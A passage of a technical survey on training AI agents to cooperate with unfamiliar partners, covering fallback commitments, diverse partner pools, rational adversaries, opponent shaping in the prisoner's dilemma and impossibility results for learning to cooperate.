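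*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes agents that keep their demands but agree to limit the damage if those demands clash. In its example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one assistant and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code. The programs first work out what would happen if both made their usual demands. If those demands would clash and both programs propose the same improvement, such as the third slot, they choose it instead.

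DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players have no reason to refuse a fallback that gives each of them the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the X–Y game this fallback is (2, 1), the same as the limit in the previous argument. The players could reach it with a lottery that gives X, Y and no deal an equal chance. The paper also shows that players may get no more than the fallback, so the method prevents the worst failures but doesn't guarantee an efficient deal.

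The proof assumes that players can read each other's code and do not expect others to punish a willingness to renegotiate. Neural networks are much harder to read than short programs. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can check afterwards and find that deciding whether a safe improvement exists can be computationally hard.

A fallback may also encourage higher demands. Without one, a first player that insists on X risks getting nothing. With one, it gets 4 if its partner gives in and 2 if not. Since it could get at most 2 by choosing Y, it has no reason to give way. If both players insist, they get 3 in total, less than they would get from either X or Y. The research agenda suggests that agents should accept a fallback only if having one does not raise their partner's demands, but leaves open how they would check this. According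 to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), by mid-2026 the group had published only initial tests of whether current models make commitments that would rule out such fallbacks.

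## Training with a varied set of partners

Stating a norm or a fallback in advance helps only with disagreements that the designer has foreseen. A more general remedy is to train the agent with many different partners so that it cannot rely on the habits of one. The designer collects a pool of K partner policies, π₁ to π_K, usually freezes them, and trains the agent to maximise its average return with the pool:

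(1/K) Σₖ J(π, πₖ).

Most of this work concerns games with a shared reward, though *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that training with a mixed pool of partners can also lead to cooperation in social dilemmas.

Average return over a pool of partners is a better proxy for general cooperation than return with one partner, but it is still imperfect. Suppose seven of eight partners in a kitchen fetch onions and the eighth only serves soup. An agent that always serves earns 100 with each of the seven and nothing with the eighth, an average of 87.5. An agent that first watches which job its partner takes loses some time and earns 85 with each of the eight. Training favours the first agent, even though the pool includes a partner with whom it earns nothing.

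### Earlier versions of the agents

PSRO (policy-space response oracles), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds the pool during training. Each player starts with one policy that acts at random, and the method then repeats four steps:

1. Play every combination of the players' existing policies and record the average returns in a table.
2. Use the table to give each policy a probability.
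3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning with co-players drawn according to those probabilities.
4. Add the new policies to the players' sets.

If the newest policy always gets probability 1, each agent trains only with its co-player's latest version. Giving all policies equal probability produces fictitious play, an idea from the early 1950s. The probabilities can also come from a Nash equilibrium of the table, but Lanctot and colleagues warn that outside two-player zero-sum games the new policies will overfit to that equilibrium. They therefore give every policy some minimum probability.

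PSRO's payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players, and each new policy has to relearn basic skills. The scalable form of PSRO fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all in parallel, each with partners from its own level and the levels below. The results table compares ten levels with independent learners in the grid-world games described earlier. The loss is the share of their return that agents lose when they switch to partners from another run.

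| Game | Loss, independent | Loss, ten levels | Return with other runs, independent | Return with other runs, ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, first map | 34.2% | 5.5% | 20.03 | 26.63 |
| Laser tag, second map | 62.5% | 8.2% | 9.06 | 23.45 |
| Laser tag, third map | 71.7% | 15.0% | 5.71 | 15.90 |
| Collecting apples | 0.3% | 0.7% | 146.89 | 138.74 |
| Reaching destinations | 2.2% | below 0 | 106.32 | 91.49 |

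The improvement in laser tag is large, although the average returns reported for the second map imply a loss of about 13%, not 8.2%. In the last two games there was almost no loss to remove, and training with a hierarchy of partners lowered the return by 6% in one and 14% in the other. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels of the hierarchy. On the third map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten.

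The test partners came from other runs of the same procedure. Every run starts from the same random policy and builds responses to it, which may keep separate runs similar. Earlier versions are also not always useful as partners. When Piche and colleagues used them with language models, doing so made a large difference in only one of three games.

### Partners from separate runs

Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) in 2021. It trains an agent with partners taken from separate training runs. As *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes the procedure, the designer first trains several pairs of agents in self-play with different random seeds and saves copies of each from the start, middle and end of training. The different seeds are meant to supply different conventions, and the early copies stand in for less skilled partners.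 A new agent then trains with partners drawn from this frozen pool.

FCP became a standard baseline, but newer tests have exposed its weaknesses. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) paired FCP agents with scripted partners in four cooperative games. In two of the games, the agents scored zero with their worst partner. One was Overcooked, where FCP's pool consisted mostly of cooks that fetched onions. The agent trained with this pool rarely had to fetch onions itself, so it never learned to, and the pair made no soup when its partner didn't fetch them either. In the third game, FCP's score with its worst partner was slightly below the best method's (0.73 against 0.76), and in the fourth it was somewhat further below (1.07 against 1.33).

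Many tests would not reveal such a failure because the held-out partners come from the same source as the training partners. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), for example, the agent trains with 16 self-play partners and is tested with 16 others generated by the same procedure. If that procedure produces only partners that fetch onions, the test will include no other kind. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports preliminary results in which FCP agents did worse when the procedure for generating partners changed. Agents trained with partners that had human-like limits on perception and movement did not do worse, but the planned test with people had not yet taken place.

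### Varied environments

Jha and colleagues varied the environment instead of the partners. In their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), an agent plays with copies of itself in many computer-generated kitchens. The counters move every game, so a fixed route stops working and the agent has to learn more general habits.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in a method called CECP (Cross-Environment Co-Play). They first trained a pool of partners by self-play in varied environments, keeping copies of each from early, middle and late in training, as in FCP. They then froze the pool and trained a new agent with it, again in varied environments.

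Their first test was a small foraging game in which two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. The researchers tested each method with familiar and new goal positions, and with familiar and new partners:

- With familiar goals and familiar partners, every method did well.
- With new goals, self-play and FCP agents failed whichever partner they had.
- With new goals and familiar partners, CEC agents did well, but their return dropped with new partners.
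- With new goals and new partners, CEC agents earned about half as much as CECP agents, the only ones that handled both changes.

Varying the environment failed here because some arbitrary conventions work in every environment. For example, two agents could learn always to go to the goal further left. This rule succeeds wherever the goals are, so changing their positions doesn't train the agents out of it, but it fails with a partner that always goes to the goal further right.

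In Overcooked, FCP and the other single-environment methods trained separately on each of the five standard kitchens, while CECP trained only on generated ones. CECP still had the highest average cross-play return in the standard kitchens. In 100 generated kitchens that no method had trained on, the single-environment agents failed and CECP again beat CEC.

The researchers also recruited 73 people, who each played one game with an agent from each of six methods in one of two standard kitchens. CECP agents earned significantly more with them than agents from any other method, including FCP and CEC. Participants rated CECP more adaptable and less frustrating. This is much stronger evidence than cross-play, because none of the methods had trained with people.

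Jha and colleagues had already combined varied partners and environments with standard networks, without much success. CECP agents also learn to predict the next state of the game, which requires them to anticipate what their partner will do. Their cross-play scores fell clearly without this extra task. The generator that made the new kitchens moves onions, pots and serving counters around but leaves the rules unchanged, so the kitchens were new only in a limited sense.

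### How many kinds of partner a pool contains

Ten training runs may produce fewer than ten different partners. In the lever game, suppose each self-play run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine 1-point levers. Ten runs would produce partners for about six of these levers on average, and it would take about 25 runs on average to cover all nine. Even a pool that covered all nine would probably lack a partner that pulls the 0.9-point lever.

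Coverage is worse when some conventions are easier to find than others. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) built a matching game with four equally rewarding conventions. One allowed six actions, while two allowed only one each. Most self-play runs found the largest convention. The researchers grouped the partners by how well they played with one another, then drew each group equally often in training. This raised the agent's return by up to 40% in a test where all four conventions were equally common. But the researchers chose those equal shares, and if most real partners used the easiest convention, rebalancing would prepare the agent too much for rare ones.

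Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, define a coverage set as a set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. In the driving example, keeping left and keeping right are enough, because one or the other is a best response to any driver. The lever game needs ten policies, one for each lever. A training pool then needs only one partner for each policy in the set, chosen so that the policy is a best response to that partner, although the agent must also learn to tell the partners apart.

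Earlier methods tried to produce varied partners by rewarding each one for doing well with its intended teammate and badly with the other partners' teammates. This score is another proxy, and it can favour duplicates. In one of Rahman and colleagues' games, two agents each walk to a corner of a grid. They earn 10 for meeting at corner A or at corner B, and 8 for meeting at C or at D. If one goes to A or B and the other to C or D, they earn 6. Any other mismatch earns nothing. The table compares two possible pools of four partners.

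| Corners used by the pool | Total return with intended teammates | Total return over the six mixed pairings |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 36 | 24 |
| A, A, B, B | 40 | 20 |

The pool with duplicates has a higher first total and a lower second total, so it scores better however the designer weights the two. An agent trained with this pool never meets a partner that insists on C or D.

Rahman and colleagues' method, L-BRDiv, replaces the fixed weight with constraints. Each partner and its intended teammate must do better together than either does with anyone else in the pool, which rules out duplicates. The method learns how heavily to penalise each violation. It was the only method tested that found all four corners in this game. In a foraging game with six possible orders for collecting objects, it found five orders in three of four runs and four in the other. The designer still has to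 choose the size of the pool, and in a complicated game nobody knows how many policies a minimum coverage set contains.

Other diversity scores have similar problems. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) explains that Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) rewards a pool for making its average policy more random. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of several pools would act in the same situations. MEP's pool was more varied than FCP's on average (0.336 against 0.309), but in one kitchen two of its members were almost identical, differing by only 0.005. CECP's pool had the lowest average, 0.299, yet its agents did best with people. A pool's diversity score was therefore a poor guide to how well its agents did with people. This doesn't show that variety is unimportant, because the training methods also differed in other ways.

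Teiletche and colleagues tried to get more meaningful variety by having a language model write the partners. The model describes many styles of play, such as a cook that only carries onions, and selects the most plausible ones. It then writes a short program for each style, and a second model checks recordings of the games and suggests corrections. They trained Overcooked agents with eight partners but varied how many of the eight were distinct. With one or two distinct partners, every agent scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average score with the worst partner was much higher, reaching 39. The average score across all test partners stopped improving after about four distinct partners.

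In the main comparison, these agents also had the highest scores with their worst partner in all four games, though in one game their lead over the next best method was negligible (1.41 against 1.40). In Overcooked they averaged 31.2 with a standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs, so some runs must still have scored close to zero. The test partners were hand-written programs, which may have favoured agents that had trained with programs over those that had trained with neural networks. Teiletche and colleagues did not test their agents with people.

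### Partners that can adapt

The pools described so far mostly contain partners that stick to one convention, so an agent trained with them learns to follow. This works badly with another follower, because each may wait for the other to begin. The agent will also accept a poor convention from a partner who was willing to switch to a better one. In an earlier workshop paper, Sriraman and colleagues compare the situation to two strangers who each speak several languages and must find one that suits them both.

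ConventionPlay trains an agent for such partners in three stages:

1. Train a pool of partners in self-play, each with one fixed convention, and group them by how well they play together.
2. Train a second pool of adaptable partners. Each one practises with only some of the groups, at least two but never all of them, so it can follow some conventions and not others.
3. Train the final agent with both pools.

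The final agent doesn't know at the start which kind of partner it has, but it remembers the game so far. It learns to try a high-scoring convention for a few rounds and give way if its partner doesn't follow. Suppose a game lasts 20 rounds, the better convention scores 10 points a round, and the partner begins with one that scores 6. Following at once scores 120. Insisting on the better convention for four rounds scores nothing in those rounds, then 160 over the rest of the game if the partner switches and 96 if the agent has to give way. Insisting is worthwhile only if more than 37.5% of such partners can switch. The agent learns that proportion from its training pool, so it will insist too often if real partners are less flexible than the pool, and too rarely if they are more flexible.

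The table shows average returns, as a percentage of each game's range, in versions where every convention gives a different reward. The maximum is below 100 because many partners cannot follow the best convention. In the meeting game, two agents have to go to the same landmark. In the assembly game, they build an object with tools that take time to switch.

| Game | FCP, fixed partners | ConventionPlay, fixed partners | FCP, adaptable partners | ConventionPlay, adaptable partners |
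|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meeting | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Assembly | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

ConventionPlay's largest gains came with adaptable partners in the matching and assembly games. In the assembly game, many agents trained with other methods got stuck because neither player would commit to a plan. When the partner in the matching game always followed the worst convention, ConventionPlay agents took three to six rounds to adopt it, while most other agents took one to three. This delay explains why ConventionPlay agents had a slightly lower return with fixed partners in that game.

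The researchers made the adaptable test partners in the table by the same kind of procedure as the training partners, which favours their method. However, ConventionPlay agents also outperformed the others when paired with hand-written adaptable partners. The games had between five and eight conventions, and the researchers specified how many the method should look for. Both the grouping and the choice of what each partner can do would be harder in a game where conventions overlap or can't be counted.

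### Partners that look for weaknesses

A designer can train an adversary to find the partners that will cause trouble, instead of guessing which ones will. In a cooperative game, however, an adversary can lower the agent's return by refusing to cooperate. Suppose the drivers in the earlier example could also block the road, which gives both of them −1. An adversary would always block it, and the agent would learn nothing because it would get −1 however it drove.

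Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. They require the adversary to be rational, which means its policy must be a best response to at least one possible co-player. Blocking the road is never a best response, so the adversary has to keep left or right. If the agent always keeps left, the adversary keeps right, which exposes the agent to a convention it can't handle. An agent that cannot see the other driver in time does best by choosing each side half the time, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 against any rational driver.

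Checking every possible co-player would be impractical, so Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) gives the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to maximize its reward with the manipulator, while the manipulator uses opponent shaping to steer the adversary towards policies that do badly with the agent. The adversary also plays a small share of its games with the agent, because otherwise the manipulator could succeed by keeping the adversary in situations unlike those it will face with the agent. The designer discards the manipulator after training.

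RPG can train varied partners that each play well with a copy of themselves but badly with one another. Lauffer and colleagues compared this with two earlier methods in a small Overcooked kitchen.

| Method | Return in self-play | Return with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 240 | 240 |

The agents trained with the first two methods stood in front of the plates so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. This gave them very low cross-play scores, which are usually read as a sign of highly incompatible conventions. The RPG agents cooperated perfectly, which suggests that this kitchen has few conventions that conflict. A low cross-play score can therefore be misleading as evidence of variety, even with CoMeDi, which was designed to prevent sabotage.

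RPG also finds weaknesses in agents that have finished training. A self-play agent that scored 240 with itself in the same kitchen scored only 4.6 with a rational adversary. The agent's strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, and the adversary went anticlockwise. In a kitchen where one cook passes onions to the other, agents trained with RPG worked almost perfectly with nearly every partner tested, while self-play agents often scored close to zero with partners from other methods. In two kitchens that were more complicated, RPG agents still did better with one another than self-play agents did, but not perfectly. All these partners were agents trained with the methods in the paper, not people.

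An agent that does well against one adversary can still do badly against another. In a coin-collecting game, a self-play agent earned 0.98 in training and 0.96 against an adversary that tried to minimise its return, but 0.16 against an adversary that looked for partners with whom another agent would do much better. An agent trained with RPG against the second kind of adversary earned about 0.85 in both tests. Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that RPG always produces rational adversaries, and RPG made adversarial diversity training about three times slower.

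Researchers do not all agree on whether to exclude sabotage. Rahman and colleagues argue that a method for generating partners should not rule it out, because real teammates might behave that way. Qu and colleagues' strategic risk aversion allows a limited amount of sabotage.

The rationality requirement is much weaker when players' interests conflict. In Chicken, going straight is a best response to a partner that swerves, so an RPG adversary is allowed to go straight every time. Lauffer and colleagues found that it did, and that the agent learned always to swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma, the requirement also allows an adversary to always defect, because defecting is a best response to a partner that always cooperates. An agent trained only against an adversary that always defects would have no reason to learn to cooperate.

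## Working out who the partner is during the game

An agent that trains with many partners can settle on one behaviour that suits most of them. If it remembers the game so far, it can also work out what kind of partner it has and respond accordingly. This is called in-context adaptation, because the agent's behaviour changes during the game while its weights stay the same. *CooT* (2026) applies it to coordination with unfamiliar partners, since retraining for each new partner would take many games.

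Learning about a partner can lower an agent's score. Always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all cooperate with an agent that never defects, so the agent has to defect at least once to tell them apart. Suppose it defects in round 1 of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and cooperates in round 2. If the partner also cooperates in round 2, it evidently ignores defections, and the agent defects from then on. If the partner defects in round 2, the agent cooperates again in round 3 and stops cooperating only if the partner defects again.

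| Partner | Return of an agent that probes | Return of an agent that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 48 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29 | 30 |
| Grim trigger | 12 | 30 |

The probe gains 18 points with an unconditional cooperator and loses 18 with a partner that never forgives. Whether the probe is worthwhile depends on how common each type of partner is, and the agent can learn those proportions only from its training partners.

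### Why mixed groups learn to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues argue that self-interested agents learn to cooperate when they train with both naive learners and shapers. In their set-up, a naive learner updates its weights after every episode. A shaper keeps its weights fixed over a long series of episodes but remembers all of them, as Khan and colleagues' Shaper does, so it can watch its partner learn. The account has three steps:

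1. A shaper that trains only with naive learners learns to extort them. A naive learner moves towards whatever pays, so a shaper that sometimes rewards cooperation can make it cooperate more and then take most of the gain.
2. Two shapers that have learned extortion push each other towards cooperation. With the usual payoffs, the extortioner described earlier earns 1 a round with another extortioner, but it could earn 1.91 by always cooperating. Each therefore learns to cooperate more.
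3. A mixed group combines these pressures. Games with naive learners pull a shaper away from mutual defection, and games with other shapers pull it away from extortion.

Meulemans and colleagues first tested this with exact gradients and policies that remember only the previous round. Shapers learned to cooperate in groups that included naive learners, but groups of only shapers stayed at mutual defection. A shaper's weights don't change during the period that another shaper can observe, so in a group of only shapers, no agent sees its behaviour affect what a partner learns.

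Neither always-defect nor strict tit-for-tat is an equilibrium in the mixed group. An agent that always defects could shape naive learners better by sometimes cooperating after they cooperate. Agents that started with strict tit-for-tat drifted to a policy that shaped naive learners faster, though they still cooperated fully with each other.

The account also explains why LOLA can fail when it looks further ahead. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the partner's current weights. After a few simulated steps, this learner still resembles the real partner, so a LOLA agent effectively trains with both a naive learner and another shaper. After 20 steps, it no longer resembles the partner, and only the incentive to extort remains. Pairs of LOLA agents that looked 20 steps ahead earned low returns. When Meulemans and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a new naive learner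 with it, the agent extorted the learner, so it had not simply learned to defect.

### The COALA-PG experiment

For their main experiment, Meulemans and colleagues trained neural networks that could not see a partner's weights or learning rule. Four shapers played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, meeting a naive learner 75% of the time and another shaper otherwise. Each series had 20 episodes of 10 rounds. Nobody told the shapers which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the moves.

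The naive learners based each update on 16 games played in parallel. A single move therefore has only a small effect on the update, but the update changes the partner's behaviour in all 16 games that follow. COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients) credits a move with later rewards in all of them. Compared with COALA-PG, the M-FOS training rule gives rewards from the current episode 16 times as much weight relative to later ones, so the benefit of influencing the partner barely affects training.

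COALA-PG agents that trained only with naive learners rarely defected at first but exploited their partners towards the end of the series. In the mixed group, COALA-PG agents cooperated with one another, but not when the researchers removed the naive learners. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected against each other even in the mixed group. The researchers found a similar pattern in CleanUp-lite, the game in which players must clean a river for apples to grow. COALA-PG agents from mixed groups disabled each other less often than agents trained with other methods, and shared the cleaning more evenly.

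These results are less certain because each comes from only five training runs and because Lee and colleagues' reconstruction did not reproduce the mixed-group results.

### Agents that fill both roles

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, by Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, removes the separate naive learners. An agent that adapts to its partner during a game behaves like a fast learner, so a co-player can shape its behavior within that game. The same agent also updates its weights slowly between games, and through these updates it can learn to shape others.

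Weis and colleagues trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1. Each agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with a random memory-one strategy. Such a strategy depends only on the previous round and consists of five probabilities of cooperating, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agents received no information about who their partner was.

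The random strategies give an agent little direct reason to cooperate. Only about 7% of them would reward an agent more for always cooperating than for always defecting in a long game. They matter because they vary so much that an agent does better by observing its partner first.

The researchers used two learning algorithms. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is a standard method that makes moves more likely when they turn out better than expected. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which they introduced, trains a network to predict the next moves and rewards from the history of the game. The agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds after each possible move and estimate the resulting return, Q. It then chooses move a with a probability proportional to

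p(a | history) × exp(β Q(history, a)),

where p is the network's prediction of the agent's own move and β sets how strongly the estimated return counts. The network then trains again on the games played this way, and the cycle repeats.

In the mixed pool, agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate with other learning agents. To find out why, the researchers separated the process into stages:

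- They first trained an agent only with random memory-one strategies. When they tested it with particular strategies, it moved towards the best response to each one within a single game.
- They then froze this agent and trained a new one with it. The new agent learned to extort it. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 a round, more than its partner but less than under mutual cooperation. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25, using an irregular pattern of moves that may have exploited a weakness particular to the frozen agent.
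- Finally, they trained two extortioners with each other. The PPI agents learned to cooperate. The A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they fell back into defection.

These stages support the three-step account, more clearly for PPI than for A2C. Play early in mixed-pool training also fits it. Agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and then cooperated more, but they defected heavily once a partner turned out not to reciprocate.

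### Why revealing the partner's identity ended cooperation

Weis and colleagues also trained agents under two changed conditions, and both led to mutual defection. In one, they removed the random strategies, so agents trained only with another learner. In the other, they kept the mixed pool but told each agent at the start of the game who its partner was. The agent received the exact probabilities of a random strategy, or a row of zeros if its partner was a learner.

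An agent that knows which kind of partner it has can use one policy for random strategies and another for learners. Its games with random strategies then no longer affect how it plays with learners, so it is in much the same position as an agent that trains only with another learner. Both learners then defect, as naive learners usually do, because neither responds strongly enough to the other's moves to make cooperation more rewarding than defection.

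If an agent isn't told who its partner is, it has to watch how each partner behaves and adjust. Because it adjusts, a partner that is also learning can influence it, which gives both a reason to cooperate.

Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on agents having to infer their partner's strategy from the game. However, revealing identities both removed the need to infer a random strategy's probabilities and let agents recognise other learners. The researchers could separate these effects by marking the learners but keeping the probabilities hidden. If cooperation still collapsed, inferring a strategy would not be enough to sustain it, and agents would also need to be unsure whether their partner was a learner.

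The test without random strategies is slightly harder to interpret for PPI, because the researchers also replaced the games used to train the first prediction network with games of purely random moves. A2C has no such preliminary training and its agents defected too, so for A2C at least, removing the varied partners was enough to produce defection.

Letting agents see a partner's identity can also reduce cooperation, because it helps defectors find agents to exploit. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 agents that chose their own partners for a prisoner's dilemma. When agents saw a partner's identity but only its last move, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions. Son and colleagues explain that defectors could find unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliated. When agents also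 saw the partner's last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, and the difference from agents without identity information was no longer statistically significant. With a longer history, agents can already learn much of what a partner's identity would tell them about its behavior.

### Whether the cooperation transfers

Meulemans et al. and Weis et al. both measured cooperation among agents that had trained together. Their results explain how cooperation can arise, but they don't show that it continues when the partner changes. For example, the agents might have learned a shared opening that a learner from another run would mistake for the play of a random strategy.

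Weis and colleagues tested one agent with particular fixed strategies, but all were memory-one strategies, the family it had trained with. Meulemans and colleagues put COALA-PG and M-FOS agents in the same group, where they earned 0.850 and 0.853 a round out of a possible 1. M-FOS agents usually defect with one another, so this is good evidence that COALA-PG agents can shape a different kind of learner. But the two kinds had trained together, so neither was a held-out partner.

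A cross-play test would be simple to run. Weis and colleagues trained each algorithm in the mixed pool with ten random seeds, so they could pair learners from different runs, as Lee and colleagues did with DUOS. Partners that remember more than one round would be a harder test.

The random strategies also leave out partners that never forgive. Five probabilities drawn at random are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every partner in the pool will return to cooperation at some point. An agent trained with this pool has little reason to avoid defecting early, but a single defection against a grim-trigger partner can ruin the rest of the game.

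### How adaptable agents go wrong

An agent that always looks for its best response will give in to an extortionate partner, whereas a tit-for-tat player would hold that partner to the payoff of mutual defection. Giving in earns the agent more, but it also rewards the partner for extortion.

During mixed training, other learners counteract this because they also adapt to the agent. A held-out partner with a fixed extortion strategy would not adapt. Weis and colleagues' staged experiment shows that ordinary training is enough to produce a partner that extorts a given adaptable agent. They trained extortioners only against the first-stage agent, so it is unclear how well the final, cooperative agents would resist extortion.

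Two agents that infer each other's intentions can also mislead each other without any attempt at exploitation. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, study a prisoner's dilemma in which each player's intended move flips with probability ε. Their agent knows ε and learns how its partner tends to respond. If it expects the partner to cooperate with probability p and then sees a defection, the probability that the partner meant to cooperate is

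pε / [pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)].

The chance of an accident exceeds one half only if p is greater than 1 − ε. With 5% noise, an agent that was 98% sure of its partner puts this chance at 72%, while one that was 90% sure puts it at 32%.

Mahadew and Shock compared this agent with one that treats every observed move as intended. With a tit-for-tat partner, the agent that inferred intentions did better at most noise levels, and the two did about equally well at 25% noise. Two agents that inferred intentions also cooperated well with each other at 5% noise. Between 10% and 15% noise, however, mutual cooperation fell to 25% of rounds, and they scored less than a pair that treated every move as intended. Noise alone cannot explain this drop, because two players who always meant to cooperate would still both do so in 72% of rounds at 15% noise.

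The collapse happens because both agents revise their beliefs at the same time. An accidental defection makes one agent trust its partner less. If that agent retaliates, the partner sees a deliberate defection and becomes less trusting too. Tit-for-tat has no beliefs to revise, so testing only with that partner would have missed the problem.

### A limit on learning about adaptive partners

No learning algorithm can work out how to cooperate with every possible partner during the game. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) begins with a game in which an agent and its partner each choose left or right, and the agent gets 2 if they match. The partner also has a safe option that gives the agent 1 whatever the agent chooses. One possible partner plays left until the agent plays right, then takes the safe option forever. Another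 plays right until the agent plays left, then does the same. The agent doesn't know which partner it has, and either first move would make one of them switch permanently to the safe option. The best the agent can do is choose at random and stick to its choice, which earns 1.5 on average, whereas it could have earned 2 if it had known its partner.

This partner is unforgiving, so Loftin and Oliehoek rule out such cases. They assume the following:

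- The game repeats forever, and the agent knows its own payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1.
- The agent compares itself with a finite set of simple strategies, such as always choosing the same action.
- The partner is "open-ended". If the agent commits to one of those strategies for good, its long-run average return will be the same whatever happened before. The partner therefore forgives every mistake in the end.

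The agent's regret is the long-run average it could have earned with the best of the simple strategies, minus its own. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for any learning algorithm and any number of actions N from three upwards, there is a game and an open-ended partner with which

regret ≥ ½ [(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where δ can be any small positive number. With ten actions, the agent falls short by about 0.32 out of a possible 1, and the bound approaches one half as N grows.

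The proof uses a game in which both players get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Suppose first that the agent always settles on one action eventually. The partner plays at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. After that, the partner plays the action the agent was least likely to settle on whenever the agent played it in the previous round, and otherwise keeps playing at random. With ten actions, the agent has at most about a one in ten chance of having settled on that action. If it settled on another, it earns an average of 0.1 a round forever, because it never switches to the action that would earn 1.

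An agent that never stops exploring fails for a different reason. The partner knows the agent's algorithm, so it can predict how long the agent will stay with its current action. The partner plays at random for slightly longer than that and would start to match the agent's action only afterwards. The agent almost always switches too soon, although any action would have earned 1 in the long run if the agent had kept to it.

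Some algorithms might do either, depending on chance. Against these, the partner uses whichever of the two strategies hurts the agent more, and balancing the two cases gives the bound.

This is a worst-case result, because the partner is built to defeat one particular algorithm and an ordinary held-out partner is unlikely to resemble it. For algorithms that might either settle or explore forever, the partner's strategy may be impossible for any computer program to carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some algorithm could succeed with every open-ended partner that a computer can run.

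### Partners that escape the limit

The agent can succeed if it knows that a fair trial of each strategy with its partner takes a fixed amount of time. Loftin and Oliehoek call such partners flexible, and an existing algorithm guarantees no regret with them. Partners that remember only the agent's last few moves meet similar conditions, and so do nearly all of Weis and colleagues' random strategies. Another algorithm allows the length of a fair trial to increase during the game, as long as it grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played.

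Many ordinary learners are not flexible. Fictitious play, for example, chooses the best response to the overall frequencies of its partner's past moves. If an agent has chosen left for 1,000 rounds, a partner that learns this way may not switch until the agent has chosen right for more than 1,000. Each trial therefore takes longer as the game goes on.

An agent can also prepare for a particular class of partners, as it does when trained with a pool. This is difficult when the partners are learners too, because each agent must then account for what the other expects of it. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt only when they have a reason to. For example, the agent could assume that a partner uses the simplest strategy that does best given its beliefs, or that it reasons only a limited number of steps about what others will do. Loftin and Oliehoek did not prove that either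 assumption is enough.

A partner's rationality is not enough to ensure that a newcomer can cooperate with it. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) consider partners that meet two conditions. Each one does nearly as well as the best single action would have done against the moves it faced, and any two of them do well together. These partners may still open every game with an arbitrary handshake. If the handshake is five moves long with two options for each move, an outsider guessing at random will get it wrong 31 times out of 32, and the partner may then stop cooperating.

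Watching the population beforehand makes cooperation possible. Loftin and colleagues propose an agent that imitates members of the population for the first few rounds, to get through the handshake and see how the pair plays. It then commits to a fixed mix of actions, chosen so that the partner's best response gives the partner about the same payoff as before. A partner that meets the first condition will find a response nearly as good as the best one. The agent needs far less data because it needs examples only of the opening. With two actions each, two players can produce 1,024 different histories in five rounds and about 10⁶⁰ in a hundred.

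The guarantee covers the partner's return, not the agent's own, and it compares that return with the efficient equilibria of a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection, so a population that always defects meets both conditions. The method can therefore help with conventions, but it does not guarantee cooperation in a social dilemma.

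## What tests with unfamiliar partners have found

In most experiments so far, the researchers who trained an agent also made its test partners, often by the same procedure. A benchmark tests every method on the same games and with the same held-out partners, so results from different groups are easier to compare.

### How Melting Pot works

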